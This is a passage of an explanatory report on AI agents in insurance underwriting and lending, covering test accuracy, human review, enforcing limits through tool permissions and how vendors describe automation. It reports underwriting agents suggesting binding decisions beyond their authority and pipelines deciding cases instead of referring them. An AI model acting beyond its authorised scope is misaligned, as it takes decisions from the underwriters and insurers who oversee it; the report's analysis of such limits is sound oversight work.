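| Several facts must be combined | 70.1% | 66.1% | 78.0% |
| Missing fact, available in outside data | 80.3% | 85.8% | 88.2% |
| Missing fact, not available anywhere | 56.7% | 53.5% | 84.3% |
| All applications | 77.6% | 76.9% | 86.5% |

Adding guidebook passages didn't help overall and slightly reduced accuracy on the multi-step cases. The agents' workflow made a much bigger difference, and it also mattered more than the choice of model. The pipeline still reached 85.1% with GPT-4o mini, an older and cheaper model.

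In the last scenario, the right answer is always to refer the case, so every error is a decision the system made without the information it needed. The pipeline made 20 such decisions out of 127, the single model made 55, and the model with retrieval made 59.

The pipeline made 86 errors. The other 66 could be wrong acceptances or rejections, or unnecessary referrals, which take extra time but leave the decision to a person. The accuracy figures don't separate the two, so the number of wrong straight-through decisions could be anywhere from 20 to 86, or 3% to 14% of all applications. This number matters more than overall accuracy to an insurer that wants to automate decisions.

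The test also probably can't show whether the pipeline turns away good businesses in difficult cases, like the shop that uses 4,000 square feet for groceries. "Accept" was the right answer for 127 applications, exactly the number in the scenario where everything complies, so it seems that every application in the four harder scenarios should have been rejected or referred. This might also explain why the single model scored 80.3% on applications missing a fact it couldn't look up, since a model that tends to reject anything doubtful would do fairly well on those.

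### Where a person can step in

Richardson and colleagues' prototype only labels applications and doesn't issue policies, and they intend it to support underwriters rather than replace them. The comparison below assumes that an insurer treats the prototype's acceptances and rejections as final, as the term "straight-through" suggests.

| Moment | Roy and Singh | Richardson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
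| Before any case arrives | Managers set the manual, prompts and tools | Managers set the guidebook, prompts and referral rules |
| While a case is open | An underwriter authorises every outcome | An underwriter sees only the referred cases |
| If no person acts | Nothing takes effect | Acceptances and rejections take effect |
| Afterwards | The insurer can reopen the case | The insurer can reopen the case, if someone notices the error |

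The third row matters most. In the decision-negative design, an underwriter who is ill or overloaded causes a delay. In the straight-through design, her absence affects only the cases that the pipeline refers to her. She can stop a bad decision only if the pipeline detects its own uncertainty, which it failed to do in the 20 unsupported decisions.

An insurer could add another chance to intervene by holding each acceptance for a couple of hours before issuing the policy. This is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and it would help only with cases that someone looked at in time.

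Reversing a decision afterwards is much less effective. If the insurer discovers on Thursday that it should not have accepted the bakery on Monday, it may be able to cancel the policy, but it will usually still owe the bakery for a fire on Wednesday. If the insurer wrongly refused the bakery, the bakery might already have bought worse cover elsewhere.

### Limits in a prompt and limits in permissions

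Roy and Singh's prompt tells the agent not to issue binding decisions. A limit like this works only when the model follows it. Without the critic, the agent exceeded its authority in 3 of the 500 cases and in 7 of a separate set of 25 that tested this limit directly. With the critic, there were no violations in either set.

The agent suggested actions outside its authority but had no tool for carrying them out, so none of the violations could have committed the insurer to anything. This second limit, on the agent's permissions, holds whatever text the model produces, if the engineers set it up correctly.

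Finding no violations in 25 cases is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as 11%. For 500 cases, the limit is about 0.6%, or 60 violations in 10,000 cases. Removing the binding tool prevents the agent from issuing any policies, which is a firmer guarantee than any test of the model's behaviour could provide. More capable models can still exceed their authority. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters (September 2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

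An insurer that does want an agent to bind policies can still use permissions to restrict it. The bakery underwriter, for example, has a limit of $1,000,000 at any one address. The insurer could write in the prompt, "Refer any application above $1,000,000," but the agent might then add $820,000 and $250,000 incorrectly, get $970,000 and bind the policy. Alternatively, the insurer could build the limit into the binding tool, which would add up the cover itself and refuse any request over $1,000,000, even if the agent had made an arithmetic error.

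Other limits are harder to enforce this way. For example, the same underwriter is not allowed to accept businesses that deep-fry. A binding tool can check a field labelled "deep-fries", but it won't catch the error if the agent misread the menu when filling in that field.

Singh and Bhowmick (2026), in *Governing the Edge*, found both strengths and weaknesses in this approach. (This is a different Singh.) Their system handles commercial property and vehicle insurance and has ten underwriting rules. Six are "hard stops" that send a case to a person however confident the system is. Ordinary code checks the hard stops, and the agents that set the price never receive a case that fails one.

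In one test case, a courier firm's main driver had three major violations in three years, including driving under the influence. The limit was one, so the code sent the case to a person and recommended declining it. A single language model working from one prompt missed the violations and quoted a premium of $5,200.

The system got all six hard-stop cases right, but its overall accuracy on 20 synthetic cases was 70%, compared with 75% for the single prompt. It did badly where the rules called for judgement, and got only two of six cases right when the warnings were softer, such as an old building that nobody had renovated. Those cases depended on Gemma 2, a small model that Singh and Bhowmick ran locally to keep sensitive data in-house. Twenty cases are too few to say much about the difference in overall accuracy, but the system's better performance on hard stops fits its design, because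 code can enforce a rule about driving violations much more reliably than a rule about whether something seems unusual.

Even the hard stops depended on a language model, because Gemma 2 read the number of violations from the application before the code compared it with the limit. If the model had read one violation instead of three, the case would have passed. Singh and Bhowmick plan for the code to use verified outside records instead, but the prototype's outside lookups returned made-up data.

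### When should a system refer a case?

Hard stops cover only the cases that someone anticipated. For the rest, Singh and Bhowmick's system calculates a confidence score between 0 and 1 and refers any case that scores below 0.80. The score is a weighted average of the agents' confidence in their own work (40%), the agreement between agents (35%) and compliance with the rules (25%).

Suppose the bakery scores 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60 on these (invented numbers). Its total is 0.36 + 0.28 + 0.15 = 0.79, so a person reviews the case. If its compliance score were 0.65, the total would be just over 0.80 and the system would decide the case itself.

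An insurer can't treat a score of 0.80 as an 80% chance that the decision is right unless it has checked many past cases with similar scores and found that the system got about 80% of them right. Singh and Bhowmick's test included four cases meant to check whether the system would escalate when its confidence was low, and it handled only two of them correctly.

The right threshold also depends on what mistakes cost. Richardson and colleagues describe the boundary between deciding and referring as a policy choice, which an insurer should base on the costs of wrong acceptances, wrong rejections, unnecessary reviews and delays. For wrong acceptances, a simple version of the calculation is to refer a case if

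probability of a wrong acceptance × cost of a wrong acceptance > cost of a review.

Roy and Singh estimate that an underwriter spends 5 to 10 minutes reviewing the agent's work and earns $50 to $60 an hour, so a review costs at most about $10. If a wrong acceptance costs the insurer $4,000 on average (an invented figure), the insurer should refer any case with more than a 0.25% chance of being wrongly accepted. The agent with the critic wrongly recommended binding in 1% of cases, so reviewing every case would save an average of $40 for each $10 spent.

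This assumes that the reviewer catches every error. If she caught only one in five, the saving would fall to $8 and the review would no longer pay for itself. Measuring how many errors reviewers catch requires experiments on people rather than agents.

The formula also includes only the insurer's costs. If the insurer wrongly refuses the bakery, it loses the profit on one small policy, but the owner may be unable to open her shop. An insurer that set its threshold purely to save money would therefore have a person review too few refusals, at least from the applicant's point of view.

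### What if nobody checked?

Suppose an insurer gave Roy and Singh's agent a binding tool and removed the underwriter. At the rates in their test, this is what would happen over 10,000 cases:

- Agent alone: 18 ÷ 500 = 3.6%, or 360 wrongly bound risks.
- Agent with critic: 5 ÷ 500 = 1%, or 100 wrongly bound risks.

The critic would prevent 260 bad acceptances, but the insurer would still have 100 policies that its own experts would not have issued. Most of them would probably never lead to a claim, since most buildings with old wiring don't burn down in a given year. Even so, the insurer would have charged too little or taken on a risk it didn't want.

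These numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. The samples are small. Five errors in 500 cases is compatible with a true rate between roughly 0.4% and 2.3%, or about 40 to 230 wrongly bound risks among the 10,000 cases. That range accounts only for sampling error and assumes that the 10,000 cases resemble the 500. Roy and Singh describe their results as an upper bound on performance in production, where files are messier and unusual cases are more common.

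Errors may also come in clusters. If an agent misunderstands a new guideline on wood-fired ovens, it could make the same mistake with every pizzeria in Ohio until someone notices. A human underwriter could misread the guideline too, but her colleagues might not, and she handles far fewer cases. For the insurer, 100 bad policies on restaurants in the same city would be much more dangerous than 100 unrelated ones, even though the average error rate would be the same.

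### Newer models and harder tests

These results come from models that are no longer the newest. Roy and Singh tested only Claude Sonnet 4.5, in late 2025. Richardson and colleagues used GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2, and Singh and Bhowmick used Gemma 2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 might do better on the same tests, but only rerunning them would show how much.

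Dsouza and colleagues tested 13 models on 300 tasks that involved helping a simulated underwriter by asking questions and looking things up. Accuracy ranged from 30% to about 90%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest. Some errors came from models relying on general knowledge of the insurance industry. When asked to suggest further cover, two of the smaller models did this in roughly 60% of cases, naming products that the fictional insurer didn't sell.

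The researchers also ran the two best models on each task up to four times. The share of tasks that a model got right every time was about 20% lower than its accuracy on a single run. If a model with 90% accuracy always failed on the same tasks, it would still get 90% of them right every time. If its failures were completely random, it would get 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%, right all four times. A drop from 90% to around 70% is much closer to the second case, so much of the error seems to be random.

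This means two identical bakeries could get different answers from the same agent on the same day. A simple safeguard would be to run each case twice and refer it to a person if the answers differ. That wouldn't catch errors the agent makes consistently.

Snorkel AI has since archived this benchmark. Its *SnorkelUnderwrite* page lists the best score as 91%, by GPT-5.4. On the successor, SnorkelUnderwrite 2.0, the leading model, Grok 4.7, gets only 30.5% right on the first attempt, and the next two models are within half a percentage point of it.

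The two benchmarks contain different tasks, so the difference in scores doesn't mean the models have got worse. The old one mostly required a single answer, such as an industry code or a deductible. The new one requires auditable underwriting decisions based on incomplete evidence spread across several sources. These conditions are much closer to those in which Richardson and colleagues' pipeline made its 20 unsupported decisions, and an insurer would need good results under them before it could safely let an agent choose which cases a person sees.

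## What do insurers and lenders run today, and why does marketing blur it?

Companies that use these systems rarely publish error rates. They report volumes, speeds and the share of work they automate, mostly to investors. Three have disclosed enough to work out roughly where a person decides: AIG, a large American insurer; Ki, a syndicate in the Lloyd's market; and Upstart, an online lending company. All the operating figures below come from the companies themselves, and most would be hard for an outsider to check.

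### AIG: software prepares the file

AIG introduced a generative-AI tool called AIG Assist in late 2024. According to Coverager's *AIG to roll out AIG Assist across Lexington by end of 2025*, it automates the first pass of underwriting by extracting data from brokers' submissions, organising the documents and showing the underwriter the main facts about the risk. If the bakery in Columbus applied to AIG, the tool would cover intake and part of the data gathering.

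By its third-quarter 2025 earnings call, AIG was using the tool to process "100% of applicable private and nonprofit submissions". AIG could reach that figure, which sounds like complete automation, with an underwriter deciding every case, and the tool seems to work that way. Software can process a submission without deciding it, and the word "applicable" excludes an unknown number of submissions from the count.

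Insurance-Canada.ca's *AIG’s GenAI Deployment Sees Outcomes ‘Beyond Expectations’* (2026) reports that AIG has since extended the tool to seven more lines of business, and that Lexington, its unit for unusual and hard-to-place risks, received 26% more submissions than a year earlier. In Insurance Journal's *AIG’s Zaffino* (2026), chief executive Peter Zaffino compares Lexington's total of more than 370,000 submissions with a goal of 500,000 by 2030. The tool may be what allows Lexington to handle that many, but these figures count applications received and don't show who decided the cases.

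More informative figures came with the next quarter's results. Zaffino claimed that AIG Assist had helped the part of Lexington that insures mid-sized businesses' property to quote 30% more submissions, cut underwriters' time to quote by 55% and bind about 40% more business (Musselwhite, 2026, *AI advancing faster than expected as AIG builds multi-agentic solution*).

If 100 quotes used to produce 20 policies, 130 quotes would now produce 28, so the share of quotes that became policies would have risen from 20% to about 21.5%. Without a comparison group, it's hard to say how much of that modest improvement came from the tool. Much of the growth in quotes may also reflect growth in submissions. If submissions to this part of Lexington also rose by 26%, the share that received a quote went up by only about 3%.

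For its next project, AIG is developing a group of agents with Anthropic and Palantir, a data-software company. It was beta-testing the approach in spring 2026. One agent might extract data from submissions, another might compare the risk with AIG's underwriting guidelines, and a third could check the price against the company's targets. A fourth would combine their work. Zaffino said the agents would "augment" underwriters and that human oversight would remain essential.

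He also said that agents can now run autonomously for as long as 30 hours, up from less than an hour when AIG began working with Claude 2.0. "Autonomously" here means without new instructions, so an agent could work on the bakery's file for 30 hours and still have no power to issue a policy.

Zaffino also said that AIG would be able to monitor each agent's activity and intervene in real time if needed. That leaves open whether an underwriter must act on every case, since an insurer could have this ability either way. AIG probably intends to require both real-time oversight and an underwriter's action on each case, because Zaffino talks about underwriters making better-informed decisions.

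### Ki: an algorithm chooses the share

Ki has gone much further towards autonomous underwriting, though for a narrower decision. Insurers at Lloyd's often share large risks. A broker finds a lead underwriter, who sets the price and terms and takes a percentage of the risk, known as a line. The broker then looks for other insurers to take the rest on the same terms. Ki is one of these followers, and according to its website it always accepts the leader's price and terms.

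*A case study*, by Worts and Whitfield of Ki, follows a North American property risk through the platform. The broker uploads a list of buildings and their insured values, and machine-learning software picks out details such as ZIP codes. The platform validates the data and prompts the broker about any problems. It also converts each address into coordinates so Ki can see how much it already insures nearby. The algorithm combines this with outside data and offers lines from several syndicates in less than 30 seconds. The broker enters the line size they want on a separate marketplace platform, and Ki's operations team "picks it up for binding".

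In an invented example, a broker needs cover for a $20 million warehouse. The lead underwriter, a person at another company, sets the annual premium at $100,000 and takes 20% of the risk. Ki's algorithm then decides that Ki's syndicate will offer to take 5% at that price, and it does so too quickly for an underwriter at Ki to have studied the building. Ki would collect $5,000 a year and pay 5% of any claim, up to $1 million.

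The algorithm has little to do with whether Ki accepts a risk, because Ki guarantees a line whenever a "nominated market", apparently an insurer it has agreed to follow, is already on the contract. But the guaranteed line could be very small. If Ki offered to cover 0.1% of the warehouse, the broker would have nearly as much left to place as if Ki had refused.

It isn't entirely clear who finalizes the line. If the operations team can only check that the paperwork matches the offer, the software has made the underwriting decision. If the team can look at the warehouse and reduce or reject the line, Ki is running assisted underwriting. Worts and Whitfield's description sounds more like the first case.

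People at Ki do control the algorithm in other ways. Portfolio managers can change its risk appetite after an event that affects the market. In an article published by Lloyd's, Ki's algorithm team says it can also "constrain or relax" the algorithm's flexibility, depending on how confident the team is in the data. For example, the algorithm has less room to vary the line size on new business, where less information is available, much as a new underwriter is given a lower authority limit. But the people who set these limits make decisions about a class of business, and most of them will never see the warehouse.

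Ki's headline figure for 2025, $1.11 billion of premium, combines $905.5 million written by its own syndicate with $205.5 million written by its partners, the other insurers that offer lines through the platform (Ki, 2026). The total covers all the business Ki manages and doesn't separate lines that the algorithm set alone from any that a person adjusted.

The company also reported an adjusted combined ratio of 91.3%, meaning that claims and expenses came to 91.3% of premium. The adjustment excludes the one-off costs of becoming a separate company; with those costs included, the ratio was 95.7%. *Ki posts major profit jump in first year as standalone insurer* (Araullo, 2026) describes the separation as a carve-out from Brit Group. Both ratios are unaudited, but either would mean that underwriting was profitable.

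The algorithm should not get all the credit, because an insurer that follows good leaders could make money even with a fairly poor method of choosing its lines. Ki could find out what the algorithm adds by comparing its own results with those of a simple rule that took the same percentage of every eligible risk.

### Upstart: what is 91% a share of?

Banks and credit unions use Upstart's AI models to make personal loans, car loans and home equity lines of credit. Upstart also arranges for investors to buy many of the loans. In its filing for the second quarter of 2026, Upstart reports that 91% of loans were "fully automated", down from 92% a year earlier.

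This is the most useful headline figure of the three, because Upstart defines it. The company divides the number of loans originated without requiring any human involvement from Upstart by the total number originated. Personal loans must be automated from the first request for an interest rate until the borrower receives the money. Car loans and home equity lines must be automated only through approval, because local rules and other outside requirements call for human action before funding. The figure excludes Cash Line, Upstart's new revolving credit product.

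An automated personal loan from Upstart is autonomous underwriting in the sense used here. The objectives and risk tolerances of Upstart's lending partners and investors affect the loans it offers, but nobody at Upstart has to decide individual applications.

The 91% is a share of loans, however, and most people who ask for a rate don't end up with one. Upstart reports a conversion rate of 19.7% for the same quarter, which is the number of loans divided by the number of rate inquiries it considers legitimate. Out of 1,000 inquiries, therefore:

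- 197 became loans.
- About 179 of those loans were fully automated.
- About 18 involved someone at Upstart.
- The other 803 did not become loans.

Some of the 803 people presumably failed the credit check, while others disliked the rate or gave up. Software may well have handled nearly all of them, but the 91% figure doesn't show that. It shows only that about 18% of inquiries became loans without involving Upstart's staff.

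The share of people who deal with a human reviewer could also be much larger than 9%. Suppose 250 of the 1,000 people accept an offer, and the software sends 71 of them to staff for a document check. If only 18 of those 71 complete the process, but the other 179 people all do, Upstart would still report 91%, even though 28% of the people who accepted an offer had to deal with a person. The 250 and 71 are made up, but it seems likely that the reported figure understates human review, because borrowers who have to find extra documents have more chances to drop out.

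The figure could also understate how much the model decides. Upstart uses AI to verify income and identity as well as to judge credit risk. If an employee checks a pay slip that the software couldn't read, the loan no longer counts as fully automated, even if the model set the price and nobody questioned its judgement of the borrower. The percentage measures how many loans are completed without work by employees, who can work on a loan without having authority over it.

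Even the fall from 92% to 91% is hard to interpret. Upstart originated 50% more loans than in the same quarter of 2025, and it warns that the percentage can change with the mix of products. For instance, a lender that expanded into car loans might report a lower percentage without changing how it handles personal loans. At Upstart's current size, the remaining 9% could be as many as 50,000 loans a quarter.

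Outsiders will soon find the 91% harder to put in context, because Upstart plans to stop reporting its conversion rate, starting with its filing for the first quarter of 2027. That rate connects the automated loans to the much larger number of people who asked for a loan. Upstart argues that the rate no longer reflects how the business is performing now that it sells more kinds of loan, which may be right from an investor's point of view.

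| | AIG Assist | Ki | Upstart |
|---|---|---|---|
| What software does | Reads submissions and prepares the file | Assesses the risk and sets the size of the line | Handles most personal loans from rate request to funding |
| Who makes the outcome final | An underwriter, on AIG's account | A lead underwriter elsewhere sets the price; software appears to settle the line | Nobody at Upstart, for a fully automated personal loan |
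| Headline figure (self-reported) | 100% of applicable private and nonprofit submissions processed | $1.11 billion of premium in 2025 | 91% of loans fully automated |
| What is missing from it | How many submissions were not "applicable", and who decided the rest | How often a person changed a line | Inquiries that did not become loans |

### How the descriptions mislead

Companies that sell underwriting software to insurers use much the same language, often with fewer definitions. One of them, Duck Creek, sells an "Agentic Underwriting Workbench", which it describes as preparing "decision-ready submissions". That describes assisted underwriting, because the decision has yet to be made, but many buyers will take "agentic underwriting" to mean that an agent does the underwriting. The name and the description may both be accurate, as with AIG's 30-hour agents.

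Ki's website blurs the distinction in the opposite direction. Ki criticises the traditional process, in which a broker can't get a line because no underwriter is available, and offers instant quotes at any hour. It also promises brokers a "human heart" and "always a team behind the line". A broker could easily take that to mean that an underwriter has looked at each line, but the text underneath describes support staff who are available 24 hours a day. Those staff don't choose the line.

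In a smaller example, Upstart writes in its filing that 91% of loans were fully automated "with no human intervention by Upstart". The words "by Upstart" are easy to drop when repeating the claim, but without them it would also mean that nobody at the lending banks, the car dealers or any other party involved had intervened.

Vague verbs cause a lot of the confusion. If a vendor claims that its agent "handles", "processes" or "manages" the bakery's application, the agent might have copied the owner's answers into a database, recommended a price or issued the policy. A buyer can test the claim by replacing the verb with "accepts", "declines", "prices", "refers" or "binds". If the vendor won't agree to any of these, the product probably prepares applications for a decision made elsewhere.

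Percentages can be just as vague. Suppose the bakery's insurer receives 1,000 submissions in a month. It doesn't want 400 of them, because they come from businesses such as fireworks shops. Of the remaining 600, it considers 300 simple enough for automatic handling, and its software issues 240 policies without a person. Underwriters issue another 160 policies by hand. The insurer could truthfully report any of these straight-through rates:

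| Automated policies as a share of | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions eligible for automatic handling | 240 ÷ 300 | 80% |
| All policies issued | 240 ÷ 400 | 60% |
| Submissions the insurer wanted | 240 ÷ 600 | 40% |
| All submissions | 240 ÷ 1,000 | 24% |

The share would be lower still if the insurer measured it by premium. If the automated policies brought in $3,000 each and the others $20,000 each, the software would have written 18% of the new premium.

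None of the four rates includes refusals. If software also turned away the 400 unwanted submissions, it made the final decision in 640 of 1,000 cases, more than two and a half times the number the lowest rate implies. An insurer that reports only the policies it issued can therefore make its system look less autonomous than it is, particularly to people who were refused.

Vendors also tend to present time saved on preparation as a faster decision. An underwriter might spend 170 minutes preparing a file and 30 minutes thinking about it. If a tool cuts the preparation to 60 minutes, the total falls from 200 minutes to 90, a saving of 55%, but she thinks about the case for as long as before. She would save the same amount of time if she spent 85 minutes on preparation and 5 on the decision. AIG's 55% could reflect either case or something in between, and the two would affect the quality of decisions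 very differently.

The phrase "human in the loop" probably needs the most explanation. In sales material it can refer to people who don't have to act on each case, such as a manager who watches a dashboard or a team that answers the phone. Even when a person must act, the phrase doesn't specify what they may change or how much time they have.

### Why companies describe one system in two ways

Companies have good reasons to emphasise autonomy to investors. If each new loan or policy needs an employee's attention, costs grow roughly in line with the business. Upstart describes the percentage of loans it automates as a driver of its contribution margin, the part of fee revenue left after the direct costs of finding borrowers and verifying and servicing loans. Zaffino presented AIG's agents on earnings calls, where the audience wanted to hear about growth and costs. Insurers that buy software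 have similar interests, because a product that replaces several hours of work is easier to justify to a finance director than one that makes a summary slightly clearer.

The same companies have reason to emphasise assistance when they talk to regulators and lawyers. A supervisor who hears that software refuses applicants on its own will want to know how. The company's lawyers may worry that an applicant will quote "no human review" in a lawsuit. They are likely to prefer saying that the software supports professional judgement, and the underwriters who have to use it probably will too.

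A company can tell investors and regulators what each wants to hear without lying. Suppose its software issues small policies automatically and refers large ones to human underwriters. Its investor presentation can describe the small policies, while its letter to the regulator describes the large ones. Someone who reads only one of these documents would get a poor idea of how the whole system works.

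A more innocent explanation is that one product can be either assisted or autonomous, depending on how the customer sets it up. A vendor might sell the same workbench to two insurers. The first doesn't connect the workbench to its policy system, so an underwriter has to issue every policy. The second lets the workbench bind cover of up to $250,000 for shops. The vendor's website has to describe both uses, and "streamlines decisions" is vague enough to be true of each. The amount of discretion can change even within one company, as Ki can relax or constrain its algorithm.

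Some answers to the NAIC's life insurance survey suggest that honest confusion also contributes. A company's public description can go out of date too. Zaffino said in spring 2026 that AI had advanced faster over the previous nine months than AIG could have predicted, so a product page written at the start of that period might well have become inaccurate by the end.

If a vendor's marketing is vague only because its product has several settings, the vendor should be able to list them and tell a buyer how many customers use each one. If it can't, the vagueness has some other cause.

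### Agent washing and false claims

Gartner, a technology research firm, uses the term "agent washing" for rebranding older products, such as chatbots and AI assistants, as agents when they lack substantial agentic abilities. In a June 2025 press release, it estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agentic AI were genuine. People often repeat the number, but the release did not name the companies or explain what test they had passed.

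Gartner's estimate also doesn't give an exact total. If "thousands" means 2,000 companies, 6.5% of them are genuine, and if it means 10,000, only 1.3% are. Gartner has long experience of the software market and may be broadly right that relabelling is common, but its estimate is too vague to support a percentage.

Gartner was asking whether products are really agentic, which doesn't tell an underwriting buyer how much authority those products have. An insurer could avoid every product falsely marketed as agentic and still misunderstand who decides its cases.

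American authorities have brought cases over claims about AI that they alleged were false, not just vague. In April 2025, federal prosecutors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged Albert Saniger with defrauding investors in Nate, a shopping app he founded that had raised more than $40 million. Nate was supposed to use AI to complete purchases on shopping websites, with people needed only in unusual cases. Prosecutors alleged that its automation rate was effectively zero and that contractors in the Philippines were completing the purchases by hand.

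Customers can't easily detect this kind of work. A shopper who pressed "buy" and later received a parcel couldn't tell whether software or a contractor had filled in the order form. A broker who sent in the bakery's application and got a quote an hour later would be in the same position. Hidden workers might give the bakery a better decision than the software would have. But the insurer would be wrong about its costs, how quickly it could expand and who was reading its customers' financial records.

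In January 2025 the SEC had settled a milder case with Presto Automation, which sold a voice-ordering system for drive-through restaurants. According to the SEC, Presto claimed that its product eliminated the need for people to take orders, when the vast majority of orders needed human intervention. Presto's product did work to some extent, unlike Nate's in the prosecutors' account, so the case suggests that a company can get into trouble just for exaggerating how much of the work its AI does.

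In these early cases, the SEC came closest to insurance or lending in March 2024, when two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 over claims about their use of AI. None of the four companies did any underwriting, but the cases rested on ordinary rules against misleading investors or clients. Those rules would not exempt an insurer that called its underwriting automated while contractors did it.

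In lending, Upstart is defending a private securities class action that investors filed in 2022. They allege that the company and its executives made false or misleading statements about its business, operations and prospects. A court dismissed part of the case in 2023, allowed the rest to proceed, and certified the class in March 2025. Upstart says the remaining claims have no merit, and no court has found that it misled anybody. The description in Upstart's filing doesn't identify the disputed statements, so it doesn't show whether the case concerns claims about automation.

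The Nate and Presto cases both involved companies that allegedly overstated how much of their work was automated. A company could also do the reverse and tell applicants that an underwriter reviews every refusal when software makes them all. Its investors might not lose anything, but its applicants would have a grievance, and they may never discover that nobody read their file.

### Five questions for a buyer

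A buyer can usually classify a product by asking the vendor about one ordinary case, such as the bakery, and insisting on an answer specific to that case.

1. **What happens to this application if nobody touches it?** If the policy or refusal goes out anyway, the system is autonomous for that outcome. If the file waits for an underwriter, the system is assisting, provided that someone opens it while the bakery can still use a quote.

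2. **Which of the five outcomes can the system make final?** The five are accepting, declining, pricing, referring and binding, and the answer may differ for each. The buyer should also ask what prevents the system from doing the others. "It has no access to the policy system" is a much better answer than "we instructed it not to".

3. **What can the reviewer change, and how long does she have?** A reviewer who can alter the price, reject the case and ask for an inspection has real authority. One who can only approve a list of 200 has very little. The vendor should be able to report how many cases a typical reviewer gets through in an hour and how often she changes the result.

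4. **What is the headline percentage a percentage of?** The buyer needs both numbers in the fraction, including what happened to refused, abandoned and ineligible applications. It should also ask whose people count as human involvement. A figure that covers only the vendor's employees could leave out contractors, or the buyer's own staff.

5. **Who can change these answers after the sale?** Someone at the insurer might be able to turn on automatic binding with a single setting, or the vendor might add it in an update. The buyer should find out who would have to approve the change, and whether the system keeps a record of it. Otherwise the insurer could buy an assistant in January and be running an autonomous underwriter by June, without anyone having decided that it should.

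## Does a person who approves the AI's recommendation really decide?

In assisted underwriting, the reviewer is accountable for the outcome. If an AI agent recommends insuring the bakery in Columbus and an underwriter approves, the file will show that she made the decision. Holding her accountable is reasonable if she would have rejected a bad recommendation, but less so if she would have approved almost anything. The best evidence on what reviewers do comes from lending, where researchers can compare a decision with what the borrower later repaid. Feedback is slower in insurance because most badly underwritten bakeries never have a fire.

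### Evidence from lending

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen asked 732 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to estimate how likely borrowers were to default. Each participant read 40 profiles drawn from 300 real loans, 26% of which had ended in default. Green and Chen trained a model to make the same estimates and randomly varied whether and how participants saw its answers.

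They scored each estimate as one minus the squared error. For example, a participant who gave a borrower a 20% chance of default scored 1 − 0.2² = 0.96 if the borrower repaid, and 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 if he didn't.

| What the participant saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| The profile only | 0.757 |
| The profile and the model's estimate | 0.802 |
| The profile, then the model's estimate after making her own | 0.813 |
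| The profile and the model's estimate, then the real outcome of each loan | 0.779 |
| (The model alone, with no person) | 0.823 |

Seeing the model's estimate closed about two-thirds of the performance gap between the participants and the model. But the model alone still did better than people using it, however Green and Chen presented its estimates.

The task was so hard that someone who answered "30%" for every loan, without reading any profiles, would have averaged about 0.806. That is slightly better than the participants who saw both the profile and the model's estimate, and not far below the model itself.

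The participants were also poor judges of their own accuracy and the model's. More confident participants were no more accurate, and in two conditions they were less accurate. A reviewer needs to know when to distrust the system, and few participants seemed able to do that. In one condition, an explanation of the model's estimate led people to rely on it more when it was right, but their overall accuracy didn't improve.

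The participants were members of the public, so loan officers might do better. The participants also knew only seven facts about each loan, all of which the model had already used.

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) studied professional underwriters at a large American car lender. The lender randomly sent about 2 million applications to either its human underwriters or an automated system, and about 140,000 of them became loans. The automated system's loans earned a profit of about 29.1%, compared with 26.4% for the human underwriters' loans, and were 1.6 percentage points less likely to default. Borrowers with the automated system's loans also paid interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher on average.

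The published version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that human and automated underwriting performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans. The human underwriters did worse on complicated loans, which firms often send to people.

Incentives were part of the problem. For high-risk borrowers, the lender restricted loans above 125% of the car's value, which is $25,000 on a $20,000 car. Lenders bid against each other for car loans, and human underwriters approved unusually risky borrowers just below the limit, where they could still offer a competitive rate. Among loans just below the limit, the automated system's default rate after three years was 8 percentage points lower than the human underwriters'.

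Nobody in this experiment reviewed the system's recommendations, so it doesn't measure the value of review. It does suggest that a reviewer who often replaces the system's judgement with her own could make the lender's results worse. To improve on the system, she has to override it in the cases where her judgement is better.

Costello, Down and Mehta (2020), in *Machine plus man*, tested what happens when lenders get more discretion to change a recommended credit limit. The 428 lenders were companies that let business customers pay for goods later and used Credit2B, a platform that scores each customer and recommends a limit. In November 2018, a random half of the lenders got a slider for raising or lowering the recommended limit, while the other half kept the old screen.

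According to the 2019 working version, *Machine + Man*, lenders with the slider had an 18% larger increase in how far they departed from the recommendations and a 13% larger reduction in payment defaults over the next two months. A payment counted as a default once it was overdue, even if it was paid later.

Many lenders in the control group could also depart from the recommendations, so the experiment compares more discretion with less. Two months is a short time to judge credit decisions, and Costello sits on the platform's advisory board. Still, the experiment is fairly good evidence that professionals can improve on a model's recommendations in some circumstances.

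### Newer studies, and a gap

There may be no published experiment in which professional underwriters review a language model's recommendations. Roy and Singh's test didn't measure how many of their agent's errors an underwriter would catch after reading its draft. Roy and Singh warn that underwriters may rely too heavily on the recommendations, which would undermine the independent judgement their design is supposed to preserve.

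*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which human evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. The researchers varied how much information the evaluators had and whether they could see the algorithm's reasons. People and the algorithm together outperformed either alone.

In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) analysed loans that a small-business lender in China approved in 2024. The lender's AI model recommends whether to approve each application and on what terms. A loan officer then meets the applicant online, usually for about 30 minutes, and makes the final decision. The researchers compared the profit on each loan with an estimate of what it would have earned on the AI's terms, and found that the officers increased profit on average.

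This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because nobody can observe what a loan would have earned on terms the borrower never received. The sample also leaves out applications that officers refused, so it can't show whether they turned away good businesses that the AI would have accepted.

A language model's written explanation could make review easier, because it gives the underwriter more to check than a bare score, or harder, because it may be more persuasive when it is wrong. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on supervising AI systems, reports two studies of people judging answers from an AI that is usually right, and concludes that giving these judges useful help is not trivial.

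A trial for underwriting would be fairly easy to design. An insurer could give the same files to three groups of underwriters: one with no recommendation, one with only a recommendation, and one with a recommendation and a drafted rationale. The trial would need enough wrong recommendations to analyze. If 50 underwriters in each group reviewed 40 files, and 4% of the recommendations were wrong, each group that saw recommendations would review 80 wrong ones. A higher error rate would make the trial cheaper but less realistic, since reviewers might become more alert.

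### Why reviewers agree too easily

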